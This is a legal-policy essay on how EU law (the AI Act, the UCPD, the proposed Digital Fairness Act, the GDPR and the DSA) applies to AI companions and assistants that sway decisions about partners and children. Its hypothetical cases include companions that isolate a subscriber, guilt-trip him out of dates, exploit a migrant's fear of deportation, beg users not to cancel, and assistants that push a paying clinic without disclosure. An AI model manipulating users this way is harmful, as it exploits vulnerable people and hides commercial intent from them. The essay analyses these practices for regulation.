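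It is unclear how poor somebody has to be to count as vulnerable. Oxford University Press argues that the wording should cover people with lower incomes generally, while the European Commission gives an example of people in low-income areas who are in a "dire financial situation". Paragraph 111 excludes targeting by broad characteristics such as phone model or city size. A dating app that shows different profiles to owners of cheap phones would not be exploiting poverty on that basis alone.

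The ban covers migrants well. Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, thought it unclear whether temporary situations such as recent migration counted, but the Guidelines now include migration status. This matters for decisions about partners because some migrants' residence permits depend on their marriages. An AI companion might use a wife's fear of deportation to keep her with her husband, and that fear would come directly from her legal situation.

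Bereavement and divorce are more doubtful cases. Paragraph 109 excludes "grievances or loneliness that may be experienced by any person". A grievance normally means a complaint, but the word may have been meant to cover grief here, since it appears next to loneliness. Divorced people could argue that divorce qualifies because the same paragraph describes a specific situation as "a legal status or membership to a specific vulnerable social or economic group". But the paragraph is about social and economic disadvantage, and many divorced people have neither.

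A mother whose divorce leaves her heavily in debt may fall within the list, but only for weaknesses that result from the debt. An AI companion uses her economic situation if it persuades her to move in with a new boyfriend because she can't pay the rent. If it persuades her by reminding her how it felt when her husband left, it uses her grief, which is not on the list, so an assessor would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

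### Loneliness that the app has deepened

Since the Guidelines exclude ordinary loneliness, Article 5(1)(b) does not protect the subscriber in case 1 if he is a healthy adult with enough money. But suppose he had three close friends when he subscribed and has none two years later, because the companion kept finding reasons for him not to see them. The companion now uses his isolation to keep him from dating.

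Article 5(1)(b) does not require a vulnerability to have existed before someone starts using the system, so the provider cannot defend itself merely by showing that the user was fine when he subscribed. The difficult question is whether his isolation is a "specific social situation".

On Galli and Novelli's account, the relationship between the subscriber and his AI companion is itself a social situation, and its design can make him vulnerable. They draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman, and on social psychologists who analyse social situations through features such as the participants' goals, roles and rules. Conversations with an AI system have these features too. For example, the system may act as an adviser or companion, and the human may come to depend on it. Galli and Novelli would have providers monitor the situations their systems create and reduce the vulnerability through better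 design.

They wrote before the Guidelines, which require a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group. Their reading also makes the word "specific" nearly redundant, because everyone who talks to a chatbot is in some relationship with it. A court is unlikely to accept their reading in this form.

A narrower argument, based on long-term isolation, seems more promising. The European Commission excludes loneliness, which almost everyone feels at times, and says that the list of vulnerabilities mainly covers relatively stable, long-term characteristics. Long-term isolation is a measurable lack of contact with other people. An assessor could argue that adults with almost no human contact for years form a vulnerable social group, much as people in extreme poverty form an economic one. The argument is untested, and the provider would reply that isolation is just prolonged loneliness.

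If the argument succeeded, an assessor would not have to prove that the app caused the user's isolation. That would help a great deal, because the month-long ChatGPT trial did not establish whether isolation was a cause or an effect of using the chatbot. Evidence that the app did cause it would still be useful, because a company whose app had isolated a user could hardly claim not to know that he was isolated.

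### Exploiting a user or helping him

An AI companion for isolated people has to respond to their isolation to be useful. For example, it could use the information that a disabled man hasn't spoken to anyone since Sunday to benefit him, by suggesting a nearby board-games evening and helping him plan the journey. It could also use this information about his vulnerability to keep him at home, by telling him that the other players would only pity him.

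The European Commission defines exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a way that harms the exploited person or others (paragraph 103). "Objectively" means that the exploitation need not be intended. Profit doesn't determine whether a companion exploits its user either, since both versions of the companion may earn the same subscription. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes defining exploitation instead as the misuse of a system for "undue gain", typically at the person's expense. That definition would fit a commercial companion well, but it might not cover a provider with nothing to gain.

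The table gives examples for users who probably belong to a listed group. The conditions on distortion and harm still apply.

| User | Helps the user | Exploits the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Girl of 15 | Helps her decide whether to tell a boy that she likes him | Tells her that boys will always hurt her and she needs only the companion |
| Man with a long-term anxiety disorder | Helps him prepare for a first date | Describes a panic attack in the restaurant whenever he mentions the date |
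| Woman with large debts | Compares the cost of a child with the benefits she could claim | Mentions the benefits every day and never the cost |
| Migrant whose permit depends on her marriage | Tells her where to get legal advice about separation | Brings up deportation whenever she thinks of leaving |

Helping someone meet people can be exploitative too. A companion might push the disabled man to accept the first woman who replies by telling him he can't expect a second offer. This would increase his human contact while exploiting his disability.

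Galli and Novelli ask whether exploitation requires a system to have and use information about the vulnerability, or only that a vulnerable person suffers harm. They contrast an advertising system that finds people in financial trouble and shows them expensive loans with a health system that recommends costly treatment without considering what patients can afford. Only the advertising system makes use of people's financial trouble.

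The Guidelines come closer to requiring use of the vulnerability. Under paragraph 110, a system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. But a provider exploits them if it knows its system unlawfully discriminates against them, is aware that significant harm is likely to follow, and fails to correct it. This could matter in case 5 if the general assistant discouraged poor users from having children while encouraging richer ones. An accidental difference might be excusable until the provider found out about it.

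### Should the list be longer?

Several scholars think the AI Act treats vulnerability too much as a fixed characteristic. In *Vulnerability. Some Remarks on the Role of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, Dadà distinguishes an approach that sorts people into categories from one that looks at their situation. Under a situational approach, a confident and wealthy woman could be vulnerable for just the month after a miscarriage.

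Oxford University Press points out that the AI Act already contains a broader idea of vulnerability. Article 7 tells the Commission to consider imbalances of power, including those due to authority or knowledge, when it updates the list of high-risk systems. Article 5(1)(b) has no such wording, so it leaves out, among others, people with addictions and victims of gender-based violence. For decisions about partners, leaving out victims of violence is probably the most serious gap. An AI companion might persuade a woman to return to a violent husband by playing on her fear of him, and she would not belong to a listed group unless she was also, for example, a minor or in poverty.

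According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the first draft of the ban covered only age and physical or mental disability, and required intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* quotes a version that added social and economic situation and a person's "known or predicted personality traits". That phrase would have suited AI companions, which can learn that a user is terrified of rejection. The final text kept social and economic situation but dropped personality traits, so a court would have good reason not to read them back in.

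The usual objection to a broader definition is that it would include almost everyone. Goanta argues in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability* that if anyone online counts as vulnerable, the category becomes meaningless. Children and people with addictions would still need special protection, but might lose it. Goanta also argues that companies could not know what the law required of them if the answer varied from person to person. She writes about consumer law, but Transformative Private Law's *Vulnerability* makes a similar complaint about the AI Act, finding its many references to vulnerability scattered and without a clear overall logic.

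Privacy is a further problem. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), an industry-backed think tank, warns that companies might collect or infer more sensitive data to avoid showing people harmful content. A dating app that had to be careful with recently bereaved users would first have to identify them. This objection is weaker against rules for AI companions, whose users often volunteer such information.

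Defenders of a broader definition can rightly point out that vulnerability alone makes nothing unlawful, since an assessor must still prove exploitation, material distortion and significant harm. But the list of vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) explains why an assessor does not also have to prove a manipulative technique. If every user counted as vulnerable, the ban could cover open and accurate advice to any adult whenever it made use of a weakness and led to significant harm, and Article 5(1)(a) would be largely redundant.

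It would be better to add a few situations by name, such as recent bereavement, fertility treatment and violence by a partner. Companies could understand such a list, and it would protect people when pressure about partners and children is especially likely to work. It would not help an ordinary lonely adult, who would still need to show that the companion had manipulated him.

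## When consumer law applies

A lonely adult whom Article 5(1)(b) does not cover can still complain as a customer. The UCPD forbids unfair commercial practices, and an assessor can apply it without proving significant harm, membership of a listed group or the use of AI. But it protects only decisions people make as consumers, and many decisions about partners and children do not involve buying anything.

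Consumer law applies only if a trader uses an unfair commercial practice that would probably sway a consumer's transactional decision.

### Traders and their practices

The company that sells the AI companion in case 1 and the clinic in case 2 are both traders, as is anyone who acts in a trader's name or on its behalf. Free apps are not exempt, because the European Commission accepts in its guidance on the UCPD that users' personal data has economic value. Like the separate Guidelines on the AI Act, this guidance is non-binding. It dates from December 2021, according to the British law firm Wiggin (2022).

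The consolidated directive of the European Union (2026) defines a commercial practice as any act, omission or communication by a trader "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product". Products include services and digital content.

A company can breach consumer law by giving one customer one piece of wrong information. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian man who wanted to cancel his cable television asked which period his last bill covered. The company gave him the wrong date, so he paid two providers for a few days. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was a misleading commercial practice, even though the mistake was honest and harmed only one person. A company whose companion app tells a subscriber the wrong renewal date is in much the same position, and it could not rely on the leniency that the Guidelines allow for incidental errors under the AI Act.

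A companion's ordinary conversation is less obviously a commercial practice. The company could argue that the conversation is the product itself, and that a sad novel isn't a commercial practice just because it made a reader stay at home. That seems right for most of what a companion says. But unlike a novel, a companion can change what it says when the user tries to leave. A message that the company designed to keep a subscriber using the app promotes the app, even if it sounds like part of the relationship.

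### What makes a practice unfair

Annex I of the UCPD lists practices that are always unfair. An assessor does not need to ask whether a listed practice influenced anybody.

Other practices are unfair if they are misleading or aggressive and likely to change a transactional decision. A trader can mislead people by giving false information, presenting accurate information deceptively, or leaving out something they need to know. Aggressive practices use harassment, coercion or undue influence. In *Orange Polska* (2019), the Court of Justice explained that undue influence means pressure, even if otherwise lawful, that actively forces the consumer's will. The case concerned couriers who waited at the door while customers decided whether to sign a phone contract. The court found that this was not aggressive in itself, but might become so if a courier warned customers that they would get worse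 terms later.

The remaining route is the general clause. According to EU Monitor, an information site on EU affairs, it covers practices that are both contrary to professional diligence and likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that people may reasonably expect of a trader, judged by honest market practice and good faith. An AI companion company could not defend guilt-inducing messages merely by showing that its competitors send them too, because a common practice may still be dishonest.

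The Court of Justice held in *CHS Tour Services* (2013) that an assessor who finds a practice misleading doesn't have to consider professional diligence separately. This makes AI systems easier to assess, since nobody has settled what professional diligence requires of a chatbot that discusses marriage.

### The average consumer and the vulnerable one

The usual test under the UCPD is how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In *Compass Banca* (2024), an Italian lender had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. The competition authority thought that customers might wrongly believe they had to buy both. The Court of Justice accepted that biases can affect an average consumer, but held that offering the two products together was not always unfair. So an assessor may consider that a frightening description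 of fertility decline works better than a calm one, but still has to show that the trader's use of the frightening one was unfair.

BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls for lawmakers to update the definition of the average consumer. The 2021 guidance has already adapted the test somewhat. For a highly personalised practice, an assessor may take the perspective of the single person whom the trader targeted. This approach would suit a case where an AI companion has learned over a year what upsets a particular user.

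The directive gives extra protection to groups who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", provided the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. In its guidance, the European Commission treats this list as open and says vulnerability can depend on the situation. A woman who has just had a miscarriage is therefore easier to protect under consumer law than under Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, if a court follows the guidance.

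### Decisions tied to a product

The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), the UCPD's original text, defines a transactional decision as a consumer's decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right over it. The definition applies whether the consumer "decides to act or to refrain from acting".

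The Court of Justice interpreted this definition broadly in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013). An Italian supermarket had advertised a cheap laptop, but a customer who went there to buy one found that none were available. According to Local Government Lawyer, a British legal magazine, the court held that the definition also covers decisions directly related to a purchase, in particular the decision to enter the shop.

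The 2021 guidance goes further for digital services, giving continued use of a service, such as scrolling through a feed, as an example of a transactional decision. The table applies these readings to decisions an AI system might influence.

| Decision | Transactional? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing her eggs at a clinic | Yes | She buys a service |
| Booking a free first consultation there | Yes | It is directly related to the purchase, like entering a shop |
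| Renewing a companion subscription | Yes | He pays for the product and keeps it |
| Chatting with the companion for another hour | Probably | The guidance includes continued use |
| Stopping the contraceptive pill | Probably | She decides not to buy or use a product any more |
| Cancelling a date | No, taken alone | He buys nothing and gives nothing up |
| Trying for a baby without treatment | No, taken alone | It needs no product |
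| Leaving a husband | No | It needs no product, although a divorce lawyer's services are one |

A court would be unlikely to treat a private decision as a transactional decision just because it affects what someone buys. A man who cancels a date also doesn't buy dinner, and a couple who decide against having a child don't buy a pram. But the couple don't make their decision because of the pram, whereas the customer in *Trento Sviluppo* entered the shop because of the laptop. According to recital 7, the directive addresses practices "directly related to influencing consumers' transactional decisions in relation to products".

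Counting continued use helps the subscriber in case 1. When the companion asks him to spend Friday evening with it, he makes a single choice between using the app and going out. An assessor can treat this as a decision about the app without having to say what the date was worth.

Continued use is little help as a basis for applying the UCPD when a companion app pushes someone towards a partner. An app that tells a hesitant man to propose by Sunday is not asking for more of his time, and its company may lose a subscriber if he marries. The UCPD reaches companion apps more easily when they keep people away from partners, because the app then competes with a partner for the user's time, though the directive is neutral between marriage and single life. With advertisers, it may more easily reach pressure to marry or try for a child, since wedding venues and fertility clinics earn money from those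 decisions.

### The clinic that pays for recommendations

In case 2, a user asks an assistant about having children later in life, and it recommends egg freezing at a clinic that pays the assistant's provider. The clinic is a trader promoting its own service, so the first steps in applying consumer law to it are easy.

The provider is a trader too, but it has a possible defence. In *RLvS* (2013), a German newspaper had printed sponsored articles without the clear label that German law required. The Court of Justice held that competitors couldn't use the UCPD against the publisher, because it was promoting other companies' products and not its own paper. An assistant's provider could compare itself to the publisher, but the comparison is weak if the provider earns a fee for each patient and its own system writes the recommendation, because it looks more like the clinic's agent. *European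 Commission issues updated guidance*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary of the 2021 guidance, notes that a company acting on behalf of another trader can be jointly liable.

A hidden payment is the clearest form of unfairness. Under Article 7 of the UCPD, a trader misleads consumers by omission if it fails to identify the commercial intent of a practice and this is likely to change their decision. Most people would trust a recommendation less if they knew the clinic had paid for it.

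The blacklist may also apply, in which case an assessor would not need to consider influence. Point 11 of the European Union's list forbids "editorial content in the media" that promotes a product when a trader has paid for it without making this clear. In *Peek & Cloppenburg* (2021), a fashion retailer had given a magazine photographs to use free of charge, and the Court of Justice held that payment need not be money. Free computing power for the assistant's provider could therefore count as payment. It is much less certain that a chatbot's answer to one user is editorial content in the media.

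Another entry on the blacklist, in force since 2022, forbids paid placement in search results without clear disclosure. It would fit better if the user had asked the assistant to find her a clinic, but she asked a general question about having children later, and the assistant answered with a recommendation.

Freezing her eggs, choosing that clinic and booking an appointment there are all transactional decisions. It would be a poor defence for the provider to say that she would have frozen her eggs anyway, since an average consumer who knew about the payment might well have compared three clinics first. Case 2 is therefore probably a breach by the clinic and quite possibly by the provider. The result would be the same if the clinic had paid to have sterilisation recommended.

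A clear notice that the recommendation is an advertisement would address the hidden payment, but it would not excuse omitting the risks or the chance of failure if the user needed that information to decide.

Suppose she freezes her eggs, believes she now has plenty of time, and stops looking for a partner for three years. The directive also leaves out this delay because it isn't a purchase, though it may be what matters most to her. Consumer law still applies to the practice that led her to buy the procedure, but the delay would at most be a consequence of that purchase.

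### The subscription in case 1

The subscriber in case 1 pays monthly, so each renewal is a transactional decision. The companion's wounded replies when he mentions a date could be an aggressive practice if they amount to undue influence. Under the UCPD, influence is undue only if the company exploits a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits his ability to make an informed decision.

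The company has power over him because it controls a companion he is attached to and that remembers what he has confided. Another factor in assessing pressure under Article 9 is whether a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement. An old rejection probably isn't that serious for most people, but the death of his wife would be. The case would be much stronger if the companion invoked her memory when he tried to cancel.

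The experimental evidence makes it harder for an assessor to rely on the decision to renew. In the study by De Freitas and colleagues, people who read the pleading message were more inclined to quit the app than those who read the neutral one, so the company could argue that its hurt messages drove subscribers away. But the pleading message also kept people chatting a little longer, which makes the decision to keep using the app more promising to rely on. The best evidence would be the company's own figures on whether subscribers who get such replies stay in the app for the evening.

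The subscription may also affect a relationship that the directive does not protect. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions a wife who discovered that her husband had spent $10,000 in an app on a simulated girlfriend. Each purchase would be a transactional decision, so he could complain if the app had unfairly pressured him into it. His wife could not complain as a consumer about the effect on their marriage.

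### Advertising inside an intimate conversation

Figueroa argues that undisclosed advertising is worse in a conversation with an AI companion than on a shopping site, because users come to the companion for care and do not expect a sales pitch. The article describes a test of Replika by Claire Boine, who had set the app to friendship mode. After three minutes and sixteen messages, the companion said that it missed her and offered to send a selfie. The app then showed a blurred, sexually suggestive picture and invited her to subscribe to see it clearly.

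That invitation was recognisable as an offer, but an AI companion could hide an advertisement much better. Suppose a woman tells her companion that she cried after her sister's baby shower, and it replies that it has been thinking about her and has found a lovely clinic with a free consultation. If the clinic paid for this recommendation, not saying so would probably be a misleading omission, as in case 2. Article 50 of the AI Act requires a notice that she is talking to an AI, but that notice wouldn't disclose the payment.

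Figueroa would ban undisclosed promotion in emotional conversations and keep commercial and personal exchanges clearly separate. Existing law forbids much of this, but a separate ban would be easier to apply because nobody would have to show that the hidden payment changed a decision. Figueroa concedes that the economic damage from any one advertisement is likely to look trivial, and sees the danger in the combined effect of many. However, even one advertisement may be expensive for a person if it influences a decision about egg freezing.

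Labels have limits here too. A user will discount a stranger's suggestion labeled "advertisement", but she may discount it much less when it comes from a companion that comforted her the night before. Keeping paid suggestions out of the companion's conversations entirely would address that problem better than a label. It would also stop the companion from mentioning a good clinic that happened to have paid, but that seems a small loss.

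### False claims about fertility

A false statement about fertility is unlawful under the UCPD if a trader makes it in connection with a product and it is likely to change a transactional decision. Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a 39-year-old that frozen eggs give her a 90% chance of a baby, when 90% is the share of eggs that survive thawing. The claim is misleading about the results she can expect from the treatment. If a supplement seller's chatbot claims that its pills cure infertility, the blacklist probably applies, because it forbids false claims that a product can cure illnesses or dysfunctions.

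Regulators have dealt with similar claims before. In 2018, when the UK was still in the EU, its Advertising Standards Authority banned a Facebook advertisement that described the app Natural Cycles as a "highly accurate" contraceptive, because it found the claim misleading. The authority could act without finding anyone who had become pregnant while relying on the app.

Whether the directive covers a false claim can depend on who makes it and why. In case 4, the campaign group's chatbot tells users that the contraceptive pill causes permanent infertility. If the seller of a fertility-tracking app made that claim to win customers, it would be misleading them about a choice between products. The campaign group sells nothing, so it may not be a trader. A user who stopped taking the pill would be equally likely to become pregnant whoever made the claim.

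### What the Digital Fairness Act would keep and change

The DFA would replace the UCPD with a regulation that applies directly in every EU country. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would carry over the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the blacklist. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) counts 52 practices on the new blacklist.

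Three changes matter for reproductive decisions. First, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3(3) would explicitly make continuing to use a service a transactional decision. This would turn the non-binding view in the 2021 guidance into law and remove the company's easiest objection in case 1.

Article 5(3) would change the test for vulnerable consumers. Sibony and colleagues welcome it as a recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. But the wording, quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), requires a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent miscarriage or bereavement would often qualify, which is an improvement on the AI Act's list. Everyday loneliness might not, so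 on this point the proposal could be narrower than the present guidance.

The DFA would also add a chapter of specific duties on digital fairness, and any breach of them would automatically be unfair. Two of these duties, on dark patterns and addictive design, could affect how companion apps keep their users. Another would apply to AI agents that make contracts for consumers. William Fry explains that under Article 26(4)(b), an agent's provider that is paid for proposing a contract would have to disclose the payment and get the user's confirmation, even if she had told the agent to act alone. This duty would apply if the assistant in case 2 could book and pay for egg freezing, but probably not if it only recommended the clinic and left her to book.

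The proposal would also require human influencers to label each paid message as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". The rule would be useful for AI companions, but the proposal defines influencers as traders who use their popularity with an audience, and a companion talks privately with one person.

The new rules would leave the central gap in the UCPD, because a decision to marry or have a child would still not be transactional. The European Commission states that the rules apply only "to the extent that such practices qualify as B2C commercial practices", meaning practices by businesses towards consumers.

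The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and Jones Day reports that there is no timetable for adoption. If the regulation entered into force in January 2028, the twelve-month delay would give companies until January 2029 to comply, and the UCPD would continue to apply until then.

### Advertising based on health or sex life

A trader can influence reproductive decisions by choosing whom to advertise to, even if each advertisement is honest. The GDPR restricts the data the trader may use. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership describes Article 9 as a general prohibition on processing special categories of personal data, which include data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. For advertising, the realistic exception is the person's explicit consent.

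The Court of Justice reads these categories broadly. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, it held that publishing the name of someone's spouse could reveal that person's sexual orientation, and so counted as processing sensitive data. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that a customer's online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data, even if no prescription is needed. By the same reasoning, data about a miscarriage, an order for ovulation tests or a question about the pill would very probably count.

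A wish for a child is harder to classify. A woman who writes "I am 38, single and would like a baby" has not stated a medical fact, but an advertiser might infer that she is worried about her fertility. If the advertiser then puts her in a group of likely fertility patients, that inference looks like health data. A break-up is probably not sensitive data by itself.

Article 26(3) of the DSA sets a stricter rule for online platforms, which may not show people advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data, even if those people consent. The rule also covers paid messages with no commercial purpose. A large dating app is probably an online platform because it shows users' profiles to many other users. The AI companion in case 1 and the assistant in case 2 each talk privately with one person, so they are probably not online platforms and would not have to follow this rule.

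The DFA would close that gap. According to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would extend the DSA's ban on using sensitive data to all websites and apps. Legal 500 and William Fry report that its recitals treat product recommendations as advertising, including those a system makes in natural language. If an assistant remembered a user's miscarriage and because of it recommended a clinic that paid to be recommended, Article 12 of the DFA would prohibit the recommendation.

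An advertiser could still avoid Article 12 by responding only to the user's current question. If the assistant recommends the clinic to anyone who asks about having children later, it may not be profiling anyone. The distinction between profiling users and responding to their current question works reasonably well on a website, where an advertisement for prams can appear beside an article about prams. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot, because the question itself may describe the user's last three cycles of treatment, which, as Figueroa points out, leaves very little for an advertiser to infer.

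Advertisers could still target people who are lonely or heartbroken. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the European Commission's impact assessment favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but that Article 12 does not include it. A dating app could therefore offer a man a discounted subscription because his messages showed that his partner had just left him, unless the general rules on unfair practices applied. Article 13 would give vulnerable people some protection on prices. It would stop a clinic from using a profile to charge a desperate patient more, if the clinic knew with reasonable certainty that she was vulnerable and the price was reasonably likely to harm her.

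In *Eine verpasste Chance*, a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Dachwitz (2026) calls the DFA a missed opportunity because it leaves people exposed to online tracking and the data trade. That criticism is particularly relevant to reproductive data, because a ban on using data for advertisements does not stop a company from collecting it, and a record of who is trying for a child can be valuable to people other than advertisers.

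### Should every online influence count?

Some researchers would extend consumer law well beyond purchases. *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief by Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) from the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory research project, argues that existing rules address single decisions, while digital design wears people down over time. The brief proposes widening "commercial practices" to include all the influences, designs and interactions people encounter online. It also proposes banning design that systematically subjects users to the trader's interests at the expense of their autonomy.

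Their diagnosis fits AI companions well, since forty mild remarks about how tiring dating is may never change any one decision that an assessor can identify. But widening the definition of commercial practices would not by itself protect the man who stops dating. Many of the companion's remarks may already be commercial practices. The general clause does not protect him because it requires a distortion of his economic behaviour, which means a transactional decision, and giving up dating is not one. Lawmakers would also have to widen the range of protected decisions, or rely on the proposed ban on hostile design, which does not depend on any particular decision.

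The main objection to extending the UCPD to all online influence is that consumer law would govern private life. A consumer agency might have to decide whether a company took enough professional care when its assistant told a wife that her marriage sounded unhappy. Traders and regulators broadly know what honest practice means in selling a washing machine, but no comparable standard exists for advice about marriage. The UCPD also generally prevents EU countries from setting stricter rules in the area it covers, so extending it could impose one standard for conversations about marriage and children on countries that disagree deeply about both.

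Defenders can reply that consumer law already applies to marriage agencies and fertility clinics, and that it regulates the trader's behavior rather than the customers' marriages. If an AI companion invents a criminal record for someone's boyfriend, an official can condemn the lie without judging whether she should stay with him. This is a good answer for lies and threats, but not for a definition that includes every influence people meet online, because most of that influence involves neither.

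*Getting Digital Fairness Right*, by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, is more cautious and calls for a ban on misleading interfaces that distort choices "in commercial contexts". That limit would keep consumer agencies out of people's marriages but leave the present gap largely open.

A better approach would extend only the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and only to private decisions that the trader profits from influencing. An AI companion company could then be liable for lying to a subscriber about his date to keep him in the app, while an assistant could still tell him that the relationship sounded bad for him. The extension would not cover anyone who steers users without making money from it.

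## Applying the rules on dark patterns and companion design

Article 25 of the DSA forbids providers of online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. These decisions don't have to be about a product, so Article 25 could protect a decision about whom to date, which the UCPD does not.

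The European Commission has already applied the ban to a design that misled people about something other than a purchase. In December 2025 it fined the social network X 120 million euros for several breaches of the DSA, including selling "verified" badges without properly checking who was behind the accounts. The badges misled other users about whom they could trust. A dating app that sold such badges to anyone would mislead its users in much the same way, and might influence whom they agree to date.

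### Which services are platforms

Under the DSA, an online platform stores information that its users provide and, at their request, disseminates it to the public. A dating app probably qualifies even if people have to register, provided that it admits them automatically. Article 25 doesn't apply to small dating apps run by companies with fewer than 50 employees and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than 10 million euros.

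The AI companion in case 1 is probably not a platform under the DSA. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) accepts that a standalone chatbot fits the law badly but wants regulators to interpret it broadly enough to include companions. It is hard to see how they could, since nobody but the user sees the conversation.

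It is less clear how Article 25 applies to apps that let users publish characters. On Character.AI, one person can create a jealous boyfriend and thousands of strangers can chat with him. The public catalogue of characters looks like a platform, but each private chat does not. If the jealous boyfriend begs a woman not to go out, the company could say that Article 25 covers only how it displays the catalogue. An assessor could answer that it also covers the chat, because a user supplied the character and the public receives it by chatting. Both arguments seem reasonable.

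According to Goutbeek, the search feature of ChatGPT, a general assistant, has about 120 million monthly users in the EU, and as of April 2026 the Commission was considering whether to classify it as a very large search engine. That classification would create duties for the search feature but not for ordinary conversation, and Article 25 does not bind search engines.

### What Article 25 leaves to other laws

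Article 25 does not apply to practices "covered by" the UCPD or the GDPR. Suppose a dating app sets every new profile to "not looking for anything serious" and hides the setting, so that many people who want to marry never see each other. The setting is a commercial practice because it is part of how the company supplies its service. But the UCPD forbids it only if it is likely to change a transactional decision, and deciding whom to meet is not a transactional decision.

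If the UCPD "covers" every commercial practice, Article 25 does not apply to the hidden setting, and the UCPD may not forbid it either. If the UCPD covers only practices that affect transactional decisions, Article 25 can protect the decision about whom to meet. The GDPR creates the same difficulty, because users' preferences in a partner are personal data, and a dating app can do very little without processing them.

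The second reading makes more sense. Nearly every platform that manipulates its users is a business supplying a service, so Article 25 would forbid almost nothing under the first reading. The decision against X also suggests that the Commission reads the exclusion more narrowly, since selling badges is a commercial practice. A company could fairly reply that the law uses the words "covered by", not "prohibited by", and that the exclusion exists to stop two regulators from judging the same conduct.

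### Whether a conversation is an interface

The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, so the companion app in case 1 clearly has one. But it is doubtful that every sentence the companion writes is part of that interface. A streaming service's menu is an interface, but people wouldn't normally call a film's dialogue one.

Unlike a film, a companion can respond when the user tries to leave. In a voice app, users may only be able to stop a session or change a setting by talking. Legal 500 reports that the DFA's ban on dark patterns would cover interfaces "whether auditory or visual". This suggests the ban would cover spoken controls, but it's unclear whether it would also cover ordinary conversation.

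A workable approach would be to treat words as part of the interface when they respond to an attempt to leave, cancel or refuse, because they then serve the same function as a button. This would cover the pleading goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues collected, but not a remark that marriage makes people miserable. The wounded reply in case 1 is somewhere in between, because it is about the subscriber's date but ends by inviting him to spend the evening in the app.

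An assessor could look at how the company built the companion rather than argue over single sentences. For example, an instruction to sound hurt whenever a user mentions other plans is a design decision, regardless of how the resulting sentences are classified.

### Article 10 of the DFA

Article 10 of the DFA would extend the ban on dark patterns to every trader with an online interface, so the company in case 1 could no longer argue that it is exempt because it does not run a platform. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes the proposal as barring traders from designing, organising or operating interfaces in a manner "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or likely to "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers".

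Article 10 refers to economic behaviour, which makes it narrower than Article 25 of the DSA in one respect. This limit seems to apply to deception and manipulation too, because "otherwise" suggests that they are ways of distorting people's economic behaviour, and the whole proposal concerns commercial practices. A lawyer could still argue that the limit applies only to the second phrase, so that manipulation of any decision counts.

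Article 10 would probably cover messages that keep the subscriber in the app on a Friday night, because the DFA would treat continued use as a transactional decision. It probably wouldn't cover messages that pressure him to propose by Sunday if the company gains nothing from the proposal.

The DFA would also ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances. National Law Review reports that these include presenting cancellation as the wrong choice and repeatedly asking people to reconsider. When Rauh and colleagues told Nomi's character that they were about to unsubscribe, it begged them not to go. Such a message could be unlawful without evidence that it influenced anybody, although the company might object that announcing a cancellation in a chat is not cancelling. The list also includes fake notifications, so a dating app could not tell users that someone had just liked them when nobody had.

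The hurt reply about a date would not be on the list, because the subscriber isn't cancelling anything. The Commission could add it later by a delegated act, without a new law, though the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects disputes over how far this power extends. Messages that use a character's supposed feelings to stop people from leaving would be a good first addition, because a regulator can test for them by saying goodbye to the character a few hundred times.

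### A switch for simulated relationships

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and the DFA are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the DFA would apply to digital products whose design encourages compulsive or excessive use, if the company intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. Users would have to be able to turn off certain features, separately or all at once, including autoplay, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, rewards for frequent use, and simulated relationships.

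Lawyers describe features that simulate personal relationships slightly differently. Legal 500 refers to simulated relationships "encouraging continued use", while National Law Review omits that limit. The difference could matter for a companion that is affectionate but does nothing to keep people online, but it may matter little in practice because Article 17 would apply only if the product as a whole foreseeably encouraged excessive use.

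National Law Review says the proposal does not define when use becomes compulsive or excessive, and expects the company's own data to settle this in many cases. A company that tested and refined a feature to make people stay longer could hardly claim that the effect was unforeseeable.

In case 1, the main advantage of Article 17 is that an assessor would have much less to prove. Once the product met the threshold, the assessor would only need to check whether the app had a switch and whether it worked. They would not need to show that the subscriber would otherwise have gone on his dates, or that staying in had harmed him.

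However, the subscriber would still have to use the switch, and he is less likely to turn off the companion's affection the more attached he is to it.

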